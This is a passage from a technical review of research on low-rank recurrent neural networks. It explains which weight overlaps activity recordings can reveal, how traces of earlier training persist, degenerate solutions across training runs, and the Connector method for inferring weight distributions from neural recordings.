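The two networks differed in |m|² and σ_am, so a recording of many units could in principle distinguish them without any learning. Such a recording can't reveal |n|², |w|² or σ_wn, which involve only the encoding and output weights.

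In a nonlinear network, the average squared current also affects the output because it determines how saturated the units are. Ger and Barak replaced the linear units with S-shaped ones and assumed a large network with Gaussian weights. This makes |a|², |m|² and σ_am visible and leaves three quantities invisible. The ten equations still closely predicted the loss on a one-bit flip-flop task, provided the learning rate was small. Larger learning rates and Adam, a popular training algorithm, made the weights less Gaussian and the predictions less accurate.

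### Traces of earlier training

The invisible overlaps might also store a record of what the network learned before. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one filter, then on a filter with twice the decay rate, then on the first again. All ten overlaps returned to their earlier values, so the second task left no trace. The reason is that gradient descent with very small steps never changes the matrix

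wwᵀ + nnᵀ − aaᵀ − mmᵀ

As a result, |w|² + |n|² and |a|² + |m|² always change by the same amount. Adding noise to the training targets removed this constraint. The visible overlaps hardly changed, but invisible ones such as |m|² drifted from their earlier values.

Nonlinear networks can keep a trace of earlier training even without noise. Ger and Barak used the ten equations to simulate ten pairs of networks with identical starting points. One member of each pair learned a flip-flop task and the other learned to integrate a stimulus, and then both learned the same third task. A classifier could tell from the invisible overlaps which task a network had learned first. It could also tell from the visible overlaps, but only because training had left tiny differences in them. With a little noise added to the overlaps, the classifier could identify the first task only from the invisible ones.

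It is uncertain how much of this applies to brains. Ger and Barak's training adjusts the vectors m and n separately, whereas a brain adjusts synapses. Doubling m and halving n leaves every connection in W unchanged but changes how this kind of training proceeds, so part of the invisible structure comes from the training method. A difference in learning curves between two animals could also have other causes, such as different rates of synaptic change.

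### Different solutions to the same task

Training can produce different networks even when the training history is the same. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function. Kim and colleagues cite Ann Huang and colleagues' *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) as evidence that artificial networks, like biological circuits, are degenerate.

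The number of fundamentally different solutions may be small. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings solved several tasks in qualitatively different ways. After the researchers simplified each network's dynamics, the solutions fell into a handful of classes. Activity in response to familiar stimuli partly predicted a network's class, so a recording can narrow down the possibilities even if it doesn't identify the weights.

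Some features recur across different solutions to the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures in networks trained on one task, but the population that generated one of the rhythms remained relatively independent in most training runs. The paper recommends analysing many runs to distinguish such features from those peculiar to a single network.

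However, a feature that appears in every run might reflect the training method instead of the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by training networks one after another and penalising each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On classic neuroscience tasks, the alternative networks stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time, instead of in fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. Some of them performed better than the standard solutions under difficult new conditions. The fixed points that Sussillo and Barak's method finds in ordinary trained networks are therefore only one way to solve such tasks, and a brain might use another.

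### A distribution in place of one answer

Methods such as LINT return a single set of weights, which gives no indication of which features the data require. Kim and colleagues' method, Connector, instead infers a probability distribution over the weights. It starts from the latent equation of a large network:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + E[n φ(m·κ + input + offset)]

Here E[ ] is the average over units, and m and n are the embedding and encoding weights of one unit. Units with the same embedding weights, input weights and offset have the same rate, so only their average encoding weight matters.

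In the four-unit example, units 1, 2 and 4 have the same embedding weight, and their encoding weights are 2, 2 and 0. Replacing all three encoding weights with their average, 4/3, leaves the latent equation unchanged. If the three units start with equal rates and receive no independent noise, their activity is also unchanged, so no recording of it could show that unit 4 is the redundant one.

Activity therefore constrains the embedding weights more than the encoding weights. Kim and colleagues show that, once the coordinates are fixed, recording enough neurons determines the whole distribution of embedding weights, input weights and offsets, if the latent variables and inputs vary in enough directions. It determines only the average encoding weights for each type of unit. From the distributions that remain possible, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least structure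 beyond what the data require. This distribution is Gaussian if its mean and covariance are specified. The data determine the mean, but the user has to choose the covariance.

Connector first fits an ordinary low-rank network, for example with LINT. It treats the fitted embedding weights, input weights and offsets as a sample from a larger circuit, and learns their distribution with a continuous normalising flow, a neural network that gradually transforms random Gaussian numbers into samples from the desired distribution. To find the average encoding weights, it uses the fact that each step of the latent variables reveals a weighted sum of the rates:

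κ(t+1) − (1 − α) κ(t) ≈ (α/N) Σ_i n_i r_i(t)

where α is the length of the time step divided by τ. The method can then generate new networks of any size with approximately the same latent dynamics. Kim and colleagues tested it on simulated networks with several stable states, limit cycles or ring attractors, and applied it to recordings from the frontal cortex of rats making decisions.

Treating the recorded neurons as a sample is more realistic than assuming that they form the whole circuit, but it doesn't remove the errors that Qian and colleagues found. If the initial fit contains a false attractor, the networks that Connector generates will probably contain it too. The method also can't identify the redundant units, because redundancy depends on the spread of the encoding weights around their average. Kim and colleagues suggest that perturbation experiments could help determine this spread.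 In the four-unit example, silencing units one at a time would be enough to show that unit 4 is redundant.
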